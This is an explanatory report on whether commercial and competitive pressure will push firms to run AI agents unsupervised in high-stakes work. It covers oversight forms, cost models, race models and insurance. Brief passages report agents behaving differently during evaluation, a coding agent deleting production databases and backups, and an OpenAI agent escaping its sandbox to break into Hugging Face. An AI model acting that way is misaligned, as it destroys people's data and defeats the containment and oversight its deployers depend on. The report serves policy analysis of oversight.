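# Commercial Pressure to Run AI Agents Unsupervised, and Whether Oversight Can Survive It Where Stakes Are High

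## What supervising an agent means, and why high stakes call for it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running commands or placing orders. Most current agents use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to decide what to do next. Other software connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a customer database or a payment system. An agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft. *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article (Kolt, 2026), defines agents by their technical capacity to plan and execute complex tasks "with only limited human involvement". Businesses pay for that limited involvement, but it also means that an error can take effect before anyone has seen it.

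An agent's developer is the company that builds the model or system. Its deployer is the organisation that puts it to work, which may be the same company. A deployer saves the most when its staff don't have to check each step. What counts as checking partly determines whether competition will push deployers to give it up, even in medicine, transport, finance and war.

### Forms of supervision

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay the 10,000 invoices it receives each month. The agent opens each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record, looks up the supplier's bank details and instructs the bank to pay. The company can supervise this work in several ways, which differ mainly in when a person checks the work and how much of it they check.

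| Form | How it works for invoices | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The agent prepares each payment and a clerk must agree before money moves | Errors that the approval screen does not show, or that a tired clerk overlooks |
| Live monitoring | The agent pays while a person or program watches and can stop it | Single wrong payments that look normal |
| After-the-fact review | The agent pays and a clerk checks the payments at the end of the week | Little, but the money may be gone |
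| Partial supervision | A clerk approves payments above $10,000 and reviews a sample of the rest, enough to find and correct failures | Rare errors in small payments |
| Unsupervised deployment | The agent pays and nobody checks in time to prevent or repair serious harm | Everything, until a supplier complains |

Real deployments mix these forms. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement and illustrates them partly with payments. At one end, a person reviews every action. In between, the agent needs approval before any payment, or only before payments over a set amount. At the other end, a person only observes and may audit later. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a common pattern in which the agent runs alone until it meets a risk signal, such as an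 irreversible operation, and then stops to ask. The review also treats autonomy as a setting in the software around the model that can be adjusted for each task and tool. One company could therefore require prior approval for the invoice agent while another ran the same agent unsupervised.

Deployers can also set limits in advance. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who work with agents, counts such limits as oversight work, along with joint planning, real-time monitoring and later review. At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy firm whose payroll agent IMDA describes, the human resources director issues a digital credential before each monthly run. The credential fixes which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, and hardware blocks any action outside those bounds. The cap on transfers limits the damage, but it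 does not reveal a wrong payment below the cap, so somebody still has to check the payments.

A partial check is more likely to catch common failures than rare ones. Suppose the agent sends ten of the month's 10,000 payments to the wrong account, and a clerk reviews a random 5 per cent. The chance that the clerk's sample contains none of the ten is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60 per cent. If a change in one supplier's invoice format led the agent to misdirect 200 payments, the chance of missing them all would fall below one in 20,000. A company can accept finding rare faults late if it can get the money back.

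Dayos, an automation company that also appears in IMDA's guidance, scored each type of internal IT request on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of these biweekly. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval before the agent acts. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

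### What makes a domain high-stakes

A high-stakes domain is an area of use where an error can cause severe or irreversible harm, often to people who did not choose the system. Medication dosing qualifies because a wrong dose can kill someone, whereas a wrong entry in a meeting summary wastes a few minutes.

Irreversibility is a separate concern, because correcting a mistake later helps little if its effects can't be undone. IMDA lists payments, permanent deletion of data and messages to outsiders as irreversible actions, and notes that even a simple change becomes hard to reverse once it has triggered a contract or a sale. Speed increases the risk, because an agent that acts within seconds leaves little time to notice a fault, and its later steps may build on the mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the extreme case in warfare, where meaningful human control becomes increasingly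 difficult when fighting moves faster than people can make decisions.

It also matters who gets hurt. An agent can serve its user faithfully and still harm others. Kolt gives the example of an agent that runs an online shop and unfairly charges some customers more than others. When the invoice agent overpays, most of the loss falls on the company that chose to use it, so the company has a reason to check. But a small supplier that can't pay its staff because the agent failed to pay it had no say in using the agent. Patients and pedestrians usually have no say either in the use of agents that could harm them.

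By these measures, an ordinary invoice agent has relatively low stakes, but they would be much higher if it bought medicines for a hospital or settled payments for a bank. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Yet it opens by noting that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence.

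### The argument from competitive pressure

One explanation for that gap is competition. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) is a short consensus paper by 25 researchers, and *Science* published its final version in May 2024. It describes how, as AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries might have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions, or risk being outcompeted". The paper presents this as a way for people to lose control by handing over influence, without any plot by the machines. The argument has roughly these steps.

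1. Agents do a growing share of work faster and at lower cost than people.
2. Human checking is slow and expensive enough to use up much of that saving.
3. An organisation that cuts checking gains an advantage, because the resulting harm is rare, arrives late or falls on outsiders.
4. Its rivals follow, since otherwise they lose customers, funds or wars.
5. No law, court, insurer or customer holds all the rivals to a common level of checking.
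6. Unsupervised deployment therefore spreads, including into high-stakes domains.
7. In those domains, unsupervised deployment exposes people to risks that nobody has the right to impose on them.
8. Somebody should therefore enforce a rule against it there.

The first five premises are empirical, and each could be true in one industry and false in another. Step 6 is a prediction that depends on them. Premise 7 is a value judgement. Step 8 also needs the empirical assumption that some institution could enforce the rule at a tolerable cost.

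Bengio and colleagues present the dilemma as a possibility and do not measure it, writing that organisations "might be forced" to cut verification. The third and fifth premises come from a later passage of their paper, where they warn that without stronger governance, organisations may delegate key roles to autonomous systems with too little oversight, take the rewards and leave society to deal with the consequences.

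Evidence for the early premises has grown since then. In a case study published by IMDA, the Singapore company Cyber Sierra says its agent cut the work of filling in a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. If a specialist then spent ten hours checking the answers, checking would account for nearly all the remaining time. Those ten hours would be an example of verification cost, meaning what it takes to find out whether an agent's action or result is acceptable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds an economic model around the gap between what agents can produce and what people can verify.

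The third and fourth premises are harder to document. Wolters Kluwer, which sells software to professionals, warns in a guide that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive. *Unmitigated?* (2026) collected the remark in its study of how large companies respond to AI risks. Because this is one seller's comment on others, it shows little more than that the industry recognises the temptation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes similar pressure on armed forces to cut corners on testing and oversight. The fifth premise is probably strongest for armed forces, since no regulator has authority over rival states. Some sources reject the dilemma altogether. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, for example, argues that ordinary management controls will suffice.

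### Why unsupervised use is worse where stakes are high

The commercial pressure to run agents unsupervised would matter little if doing so were acceptable in high-stakes work. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes a general case against ceding control. The four researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, sort systems into five levels. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and when to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code. The researchers then assess how risks and benefits change from level to level for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. Risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy, but the benefits for efficiency can grow too.

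Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent that has access to its owner's bank account so that it can shop, and could also drain the account. In early 2025 they wrote that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that buy things on their own because of this risk. By mid-2026, IMDA was pointing deployers to commerce protocols for agents from OpenAI, Google and Alipay.

The paper bases its rankings on a reading of product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news, and it offers no accident rates. It also uses "fully autonomous" to mean something different from "unsupervised". The invoice agent picks from a handful of fixed tools, which puts it below the top level, but a company can still run it with nobody watching. A coding agent that writes and runs its own programs in an isolated test environment reaches the top level even if an engineer reviews every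 line before use. The paper concludes that full autonomy has no clear benefit, but it also says accurate systems could become more useful as autonomy rises. Its narrower point, that errors can spread further before anybody stops them as people hand over more control, still applies to supervision.

It is difficult to learn in advance how often such errors occur. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argued against fully autonomous AI decisions because AI systems often give reasonable results but not highly reliable ones, and the difference is hard to see in a test. Suppose the invoice agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 invoices, and the company tries it on 1,000 old invoices before launch. There is about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) that the test will show no serious mistakes. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no worse than one in 10,000,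 the company would need about 30,000 invoices in a row without a serious mistake. Those invoices would also have to resemble next year's, including any that a fraudster designs to mislead the agent.

Bengio and colleagues also point out that tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, since it may behave differently in a slightly different setting. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may also change their behaviour during an evaluation. Supervising agents in use catches some of what testing missed. People make rare mistakes too, and an agent may make fewer than the person it replaces, so rare mistakes alone do not establish that an agent needs supervision.

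Copies of one AI model share their weaknesses, so a forgery that works on one copy will probably work on many others, at every company that uses the model. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems "can be replicated by the millions". By contrast, a forger who fools one of a company's 50 clerks may fail with the next, because the clerks have different habits.

The same problem affects checks that rely on a second AI system. If two independent checkers each miss one bad invoice in 100, both miss the same invoice only once in 10,000. If the second checker is a copy that overlooks exactly the same invoices as the first, the rate stays at one in 100. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that a checker will inherit an agent's failures if it shares the agent's model assumptions or data. Agents can respond differently to identical prompts, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes, so copies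 do not always make the same mistakes. How often they do in practice is an open question.

Mitchell and colleagues recount a false alarm from 1980 that shows the value of an independent check. Computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. This is a single episode, and human judgement had the help of a second source of information.

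Fewer kinds of supervision are adequate when harm is permanent. Reviewing a wrong drug dose afterwards may protect the next patient, but it comes too late for the one who received it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that agents which perform irreversible actions need ways for people to intervene in real time, including confirmation before high-impact steps. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency gains until security practices and standards mature. Deployers who follow that advice give up some of the advantage that, according to the pressure argument, they must keep.

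Finally, someone must be able to answer for the harm an agent does, by explaining what happened, compensating the victim and facing a penalty. A human clerk who pays invoices usually behaves tolerably well even when nobody is watching, because he wants to keep his job and stay out of court. Kolt asks whether AI agents can be kept in check in similar ways. He starts from the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which arise when people delegate work to others whose knowledge and interests differ from their own. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and he sees difficulties in applying each to AI agents.

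A bonus does not motivate a system that does not value money. A developer could try to make the agent care about its own resources, but the agent would then have interests that compete with its user's, which is the conflict that incentives are meant to remove. An agent that pays the wrong supplier is also often incompetent rather than disloyal, and incentives do little to fix incompetence. Monitoring becomes expensive when agents work at superhuman speed and scale. Kolt also cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the circularity of asking people to monitor systems designed to outperform people. AI monitors might keep pace, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. Enforcement is difficult too, because shutting down an agent can disrupt important operations that depend on it, and neither fines nor prison deter a system with no stake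 in money or freedom.

This is legal and economic theory, and Kolt claims only that the remedies might fail. His analysis implies that checking matters more if incentives do not restrain an agent, but that a duty to check will achieve little if people cannot keep up with the agent. His proposals therefore concentrate on the firms and people around the agent. He wants agents that respect interests beyond their user's, much better visibility into how agents operate, and liability for those who design, run and use them. Agents have an advantage over clerks in that developers can make them keep detailed records automatically, but records do not always show who is responsible. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which several agents jointly approve a payment, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error.

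Researchers could settle much of this case by estimating how often an agent fails, whether copies fail together and how much of a loss a deployer recovers. But measurement cannot establish how much risk a company should be allowed to impose on people who never agreed to it, or whether a victim is owed a human who can be held accountable even when the agent errs less often than a person would. Bengio and colleagues take a position on a related value question by placing the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that they keep risks within acceptable limits. Someone who gives more weight to the benefits of early use could accept the same facts and place the burden on critics.

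### Impossible, unaffordable and nominal oversight

Claims that people can no longer oversee agents often conflate situations that need different responses. Oversight is impossible when no person or program could find a failure in time, whatever the budget. A business adviser's column on Mondaq argues that keeping a "human-in-the-loop" is impossible for agents that are both complex and consequential, such as those that orchestrate payments, because they are too fast and opaque, and handle too much data, for people to follow. The column is an opinion piece and reports no test. It proposes using automated monitors that report to people, which is itself a form of live monitoring.

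*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the more limited claim that people cannot approve each action once the chain of actions grows long and complex. It recommends approval at defined points, monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, depending on the action's risk and reversibility. On that view, people can still supervise an agent even when they cannot approve every step in advance. One test is whether people could check the agent's actions if it ran more slowly. If the company could hold each payment for a day without ruining its business, oversight is possible and the dispute is about how much it costs.

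Oversight is unaffordable when checking works but its cost cancels the gain from using the agent, or puts the deployer behind rivals who skip it. IMDA's remark that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes "impractical at scale" seems to describe this problem. Better design can lower the cost. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes software that holds one action for a person's decision while continuing any work that doesn't depend on it, so one suspicious invoice in a batch of 10,000 need not delay the rest. Affordability also depends on competitors, since a checking cost that would sink one company on its own may be bearable if the law imposes it on the whole industry.

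Nominal oversight is review that exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome. It often results from approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many mostly harmless actions. A clerk who works 160 hours a month and must approve 10,000 invoices has less than a minute for each, and nearly all of them are correct. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that excessive oversight reduces the efficiency gain and degrades the quality of review, so a deployer can spend more on checking that is less effective. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that with too few prompts, a person may be asked only after an irreversible step, and it regards the right balance as unresolved.

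*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error. Even an attentive clerk who agrees to "pay these 40 suppliers" does not see that one account number is wrong. The clerk may still take the blame. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports a legal scholar's warning that human overseers risk becoming a "liability sponge" for failures they could not realistically prevent.

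IMDA suggests that deployers track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and fast approvals may signal rubber-stamping. But reviewers would also reject few actions if the agent were nearly always right. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of intervention and the success of recovery. A company could measure detection by slipping forged invoices into the queue and counting how many the clerk stops.

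## When leaving an agent unchecked pays

A company may learn that its clerk stops most forged invoices and still decide that the clerk costs too much. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini of MIT, Xiang Hui of Washington University in St. Louis and Jane Wu of UCLA, explains when a firm profits from leaving an agent's work unchecked and why this may become true of more work as agents improve. The paper is theoretical and estimates nothing from data. It only sketches some of its extensions, including one on how much checking a firm would choose to buy.

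### Two costs that move at different speeds

The model lines up all the tasks in an economy from the easiest to automate to the hardest and gives each a number i between 0 and 1. The cost of having an agent do a task is

c_A(i) = i / K

where K stands for computing power combined with the knowledge that agents can reuse. A firm hands the task to an agent when this cost is below w, the human wage. If w is 1 and K is 0.5, agents are cheaper than people for the easiest half of all tasks. Doubling K makes them cheaper for the other half too.

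The cost of checking a task follows a different rule:

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

Here t is the time it takes to learn whether a result is right, and S is the stock of human experience. A compiler reports a programming error within milliseconds, whereas a venture capital fund may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. A long wait makes checking expensive even if reading the work takes ten minutes, because whoever approves it remains responsible until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost, since an expert can often foresee a bad outcome. The firm checks a task only if the cost is below B, the most it will spend on checking.

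Computing power can grow quickly, but people gain experience mainly by working. When agents take over routine work, juniors lose the practice that would have made them good reviewers, which the paper calls the missing junior loop. In the paper's simplified model, experience settles at the amount of routine work and simulated practice people do, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If agents take half the routine work and no simulated practice replaces it, experience eventually halves and checking costs twice as much at the same wage. Hiring the most experienced people doesn't necessarily solve this, because pay may rise faster with experience than speed does.

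The paper cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaces work instead of assisting it. This supports the claim that entry-level work is shrinking, but it is still a guess that reviewers will be worse in ten years.

Catalini and his co-authors define the measurability gap as the difference between the share of tasks agents can do cheaply and the share people can afford to check. If agents can cheaply do 70 per cent of tasks and people can afford to check 50 per cent, the gap is 20 points. This understates the problem if only people can do some of the checkable tasks. If those make up 20 of the 50 points, people can check just 30 points of the agents' work, and the other 40 go unchecked. Catalini and his co-authors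 acknowledge this and treat the unchecked work as the real source of danger.

The two costs divide work into four zones. The plumber in the table is an added example, and the others adapt the paper's own.

| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: a short piece of code that a person can verify in seconds | Runaway risk zone: a trading agent that earns steady returns while building up hidden risk |
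| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone: a plumber's repair | Pure tacit zone: choosing which start-up to fund |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, and a loss of experience moves them from left to right, so both enlarge the runaway risk zone. Oversight is possible but too expensive for some tasks in that zone, and impossible for others because the outcome is known too late or the system is too complex.

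### Why a firm would accept the risk

In this model, a firm weighs the cost of checking its agents against what it would have to pay for the harm they cause. That payment depends on how much work the agents do, how much of that work nobody reliably verifies, how far the agents depart from what people want, and the price the firm faces for the resulting harm. If that price falls towards zero, so does the budget for checking, however large the harm. The firm has more reason to check when it runs more agents and less when they behave better.

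A firm that pays to check its agents also helps create tools, legal precedents and safety knowledge that competitors can use for free. Each firm would therefore tend to check too little, even if it were liable for part of the damage its agents caused.

The paper's wider forecast is bleaker than its account of the firm because its model counts only verified agent work as useful output. An agent that pays 9,990 of 10,000 invoices correctly is useful whether or not anyone checked, so the forecast of a "Hollow Economy", in which activity booms while real value falls, rests partly on this way of counting. Not all of the paper's precedents fit its argument, either. Zillow, a US property company, overvalued houses with a pricing algorithm in 2021, but it built up the risk on its own balance sheet. Misjudging a risk that is largely your own is a different failure from passing a known risk to others.

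A simpler inequality, this reference's own and with invented numbers, shows how a firm's interest in review can part from society's. Review of a decision pays for the firm when

c < p × d × L × s

where c is the cost of the review, p the chance that the agent has made an error, d the share of errors the reviewer catches, L the loss from an uncaught error and s the share of that loss that the firm bears. Suppose a review costs $5, the agent errs in 1 per cent of decisions, the reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors and each uncaught error costs $1,000. Review then prevents an average loss of $6 per decision, which is more than it costs. But a firm that bears a tenth of the loss saves only $0.60, so it drops the review. It would keep the reviewer only if it bore more than about 83 per cent of the loss ($5 divided by $6).

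Whether leaving an agent unchecked pays depends on the reviewer, the agent and the stakes. Each row below changes one number and keeps the cost of review at $5.

| Case | Average loss prevented per decision | Saving to a firm bearing 10% | Worth it to society? | Worth it to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $6 | $0.60 | Yes | No |
| Reviewer catches 10% of errors | $1 | $0.10 | No | No |
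| Agent errs in 0.1% of decisions | $0.60 | $0.06 | No | No |
| Each error costs $100,000 | $600 | $60 | Yes | Yes |

With the other numbers at their starting values, a reviewer has to catch at least half of all errors to be worth $5 even to society. A reviewer who catches 10 per cent would still not be worth $5 if the firm had to pay for every dollar of harm, so a rule that requires human review can waste money if nobody checks how well the reviewers perform. Researchers have begun to measure how well people oversee coding agents.

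The last row complicates the argument from competitive pressure, because high stakes give a firm more reason to check. If each error caused a $100,000 loss, the firm would review every decision even if it bore only 1 per cent of that loss. A firm is therefore most tempted to leave an agent unsupervised in a high-stakes domain when it bears almost none of the harm, when errors are very rare, or when only an expensive expert can find them. If errors are rare enough, not reviewing each decision may also be right for society on average. However, the formula undervalues spot checks, because reviewing one invoice can expose a fault that affects thousands of others.

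### What competition adds

A firm can also lose customers if its checks are slow. Let g be the profit per decision that the firm loses to faster or cheaper rivals because it reviews. Review then pays only if c + g is less than p × d × L × s. In the starting case, a g of $2 raises the left side to $7, so even a firm that bears the whole loss stops reviewing. Most of that $2 is not a loss to society, because rivals gain it, though customers who value speed do lose something. If every competitor had to review, most of g would disappear.

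*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of this kind of pressure. It deals with teams racing to build the first powerful AI, so it applies to deployment only by analogy. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing.

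Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth the safety level times e, so the expected gain is ε × safety × e/μ. Against that, the team adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n, with n teams, where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

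safety = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the risk is 80 per cent. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they take full precautions and the risk is zero.

In this model, more information increases the risk. With two teams, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and stays at that level if each also knows the other's. A later model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, qualifies that result. Teams may compete less if they discover that they are far apart in capability, but may cut corners if they discover that they are close.

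The racers in Armstrong and colleagues' model cut safety even though they lose everything in a disaster. Making a firm bear the harm it causes therefore may not stop it from cutting safety when the prize for beating a rival is large. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) introduces a race model that similarly separates the harm developers impose on others from the contest between them.

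Most markets for deployed agents offer no such single prize. A hospital that adopts an agent six months after its neighbour keeps most of its patients, while an army that reacts more slowly than its enemy may lose a battle. Regulators can also make skipping precautions less profitable. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two developers divide a fixed benefit in each round in proportion to their speed, and a developer that skips precautions earns nothing if others find out. Under that rule alone, a careless developer that is twice as fast as a careful one takes two-thirds of the benefit instead of the half it would get at equal speed. It loses that advantage, on average, if the chance of exposure is above 25 per cent. The full game also has a prize for finishing, which can make a larger risk worth taking.

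### Evidence that firms feel the pressure

Executives have been open about wanting less human involvement. Phil Dawson of Armilla, a specialist insurer of AI risks, said in March 2026 that the aim of advanced AI is "to substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". Dawson also described a commercial real estate firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and ended up with a special policy (AFP, *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?*, Newsmax, 2026). Rune Kvist, chief executive of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, expected insurance for agents that work without constant human oversight to become big business (Fortune, 2025). His start-up combines a safety standard, audits and insurance for agents.

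Both men sell protection against unsupervised agents, so they have an interest in describing such agents as inevitable. Surveys from companies that sell agents or monitoring software deserve similar skepticism. The executives' statements are decent evidence that customers are asking about unsupervised use, but they do not show how many firms have dropped a check because a rival did.

Some of the pressure comes from employees. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites the management scholar Ethan Mollick on workers who secretly use AI to produce more, while their employers rarely credit careful checking when measuring performance. In terms of the inequality, such a worker gains from the extra output and bears little of the loss from an error, even if the company bears all of it. A company can therefore end up with unchecked AI work that its managers never chose to allow.

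*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers more direct evidence on how people respond to rivals. Participants in a stylised race repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The paper concludes that appetite for risk alone does not explain this behaviour. The results suggest that struggling firms may be the first to drop a check, although players in a game do not face lawsuits, regulators or a board of directors.

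### How liability and insurance change the sum

A firm usually bears only part of the harm it causes. Victims may not know that an agent made the decision, or may each lose too little to justify a lawsuit. A firm with $10 million in assets cannot pay for a $1 billion disaster, so it bears at most 1 per cent of the loss. Contracts also shift losses. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, AI vendors cap their liability to the businesses that deploy their products, which shifts the remaining risk to those businesses and then to consumers.

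Liability law can raise the firm's share of the loss by making it easier for victims to sue, as the European Union's revised product liability rules aim to do for software. In a model by Catalini and his co-authors, liability, compulsory insurance and audit-trail requirements all raise the amount that a firm will spend on checking. But liability gives the firm a reason to find the cheapest way to avoid the loss, and instead of review that might be a better agent, a limit on what the agent can do or no agent at all.

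Insurance can strengthen this incentive or remove it. In the starting case, the expected loss is $10 for an unreviewed decision and $4 for a reviewed one. If the firm is fully liable and its premiums reflect that difference, review saves it $6 in premiums and is worth the $5 cost. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, review saves the firm nothing. A liability insurer pays only what the firm owes, so insurance does not help with harm for which nobody can hold the firm responsible.

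Insurers have trouble charging for the difference. CSIS argues that they cannot see which models their customers run, how customers govern them, or whether the controls customers claim to have are real. They also lack data on how often losses occur and how large they could become. One fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company, but he regarded simultaneous claims across many companies as a different kind of risk.

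So far, many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard wording for US commercial insurance, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The wording applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that an insurer may not have to show AI was the only cause. The insurer Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion that may apply to any claim involving the use of AI.

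CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites reporting by The Information that state commissioners approved over 80 per cent of requests. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved. AIG, for instance, told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. But a lawyer Jergler interviewed expected the filings to lead to adoption soon.

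These exclusions are a blunt way of encouraging supervision. Verisk's descriptions of its forms mention no exception for output that a person has reviewed, so a careful firm could lose its cover along with a careless one. A wealthy firm without cover has more reason to prevent errors because it pays for them itself, but a firm with few assets may carry on and leave its victims uncompensated. CSIS expects many businesses to give up uses of AI that they cannot insure, partly because customers often refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers. That would reduce both supervised and unsupervised deployment.

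Other insurers sell cover designed for agents, with different attitudes to human review.

- Munich Re's aiSure insures the performance of an AI model. According to Gadget's *aiSure insures against AI errors*, it is meant for decisions that AI makes on its own, while work that a professional still reviews belongs under professional indemnity insurance.
- Armilla tests a model and examines the client's risk management before it offers cover. It avoids medical diagnostics and mental health applications.
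- Cowbell will sell a policy to small and medium-sized US businesses from January 2027. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, lists agents that exceed their authorised scope or act without a required approval among the events it covers. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* adds that it may pay for misdirected transactions.

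The company with the invoice agent might buy Cowbell's policy. The policy would reward supervision if Cowbell charged less to firms that enforce their approval rules. Otherwise, the company could relax those rules and let the insurer pay for the mistakes. Munich Re's product shows that an insurer doesn't necessarily need a human reviewer if it can measure how often the model fails.

Insurers may come to treat supervision as a separate factor. The law firm Browne Jacobson wrote in *When AI goes off-script* (August 2026) that insurers were beginning to distinguish AI under meaningful human oversight from fully autonomous systems. It suggests asking whether a named person is accountable for each system and what stops an agent from going beyond its remit. Firms with poor answers may face higher premiums or lose cover. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley already ask about AI governance as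 a condition of cover. But a firm whose oversight is only nominal can still give good written answers, which is one reason CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to verify what firms claim. Specialist cover also remains small, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer.

### Whether ordinary management is enough

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks firms do not have to choose between close supervision and none. In a 2025 reply to Bengio and colleagues in his newsletter, Understanding AI, he concedes that step-by-step approval works badly. While testing the coding agent Claude Code, he often did not understand what it was asking to do, and he began giving it blanket permission for common commands. He would instead rely on controls that companies already use for their staff.

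One way to let an agent work unsupervised is to restrict its access. A company can run a separate copy of the agent for each task in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds only what the task requires and usually no customer data. Nobody needs to watch each step, because the agent can't affect anything outside the sandbox. When it has finished, the company treats the result as a proposal. Automated tests and an experienced colleague examine it, then the company releases it to perhaps 1 per cent of users and reverses the change if something goes wrong.

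Restricted access and staged release reduce the inequality's L, the loss from an error, while automated tests make checking cheaper. If these controls cut the loss from $1,000 to $100, reviewing each step saves society only $0.60, so dropping a $5 review is sensible. This part of Lee's argument is compatible with *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which holds that people can safely use an agent if they can check its result, even when they don't understand how it got there.

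A sandbox offers less protection when an agent's job is to act on the outside world. A coding agent can be useful even if it only produces drafts, but an invoice agent that never moves money saves little work. Firms also give agents more access than they should. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds, using an access token with too many permissions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. The newest surviving copy was three months old. A token with fewer permissions would have limited the damage, which supports Lee's remedy, but the case also shows that a firm may not apply it even when its own data are at risk.

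One of Lee's readers objected that a capable agent might break out of its sandbox or persuade people to approve a bad plan. Lee answers part of this by comparing agents to dishonest employees, whom organisations already manage, and says he does not expect superintelligence. The objection became less hypothetical in 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during a hacking test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

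Staged release works best for large deployers. If a fault harms one user in 10,000 and a company with a million users starts with 1 per cent of them, the fault has about a 63 per cent chance of appearing in the trial. If a hospital group with 10,000 patients starts with 100, the chance is about 1 per cent. The hospital also cannot count on undoing harm to those patients by reversing the change.

Lee's argument about speed is more persuasive for big projects. An agent may draw up plans for a factory in five minutes, but construction takes months or years, so a week of review adds only about 1 per cent to a two-year project. The review may also improve the design, because executives often discover what they want when they see a concrete proposal. He says decisions are almost always carried out at the speed of the physical world. That isn't true of payments, securities trades or decisions on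 insurance claims, which software can complete at once. If an agent pays an invoice in a second, a one-minute check makes the payment take about 60 times as long.

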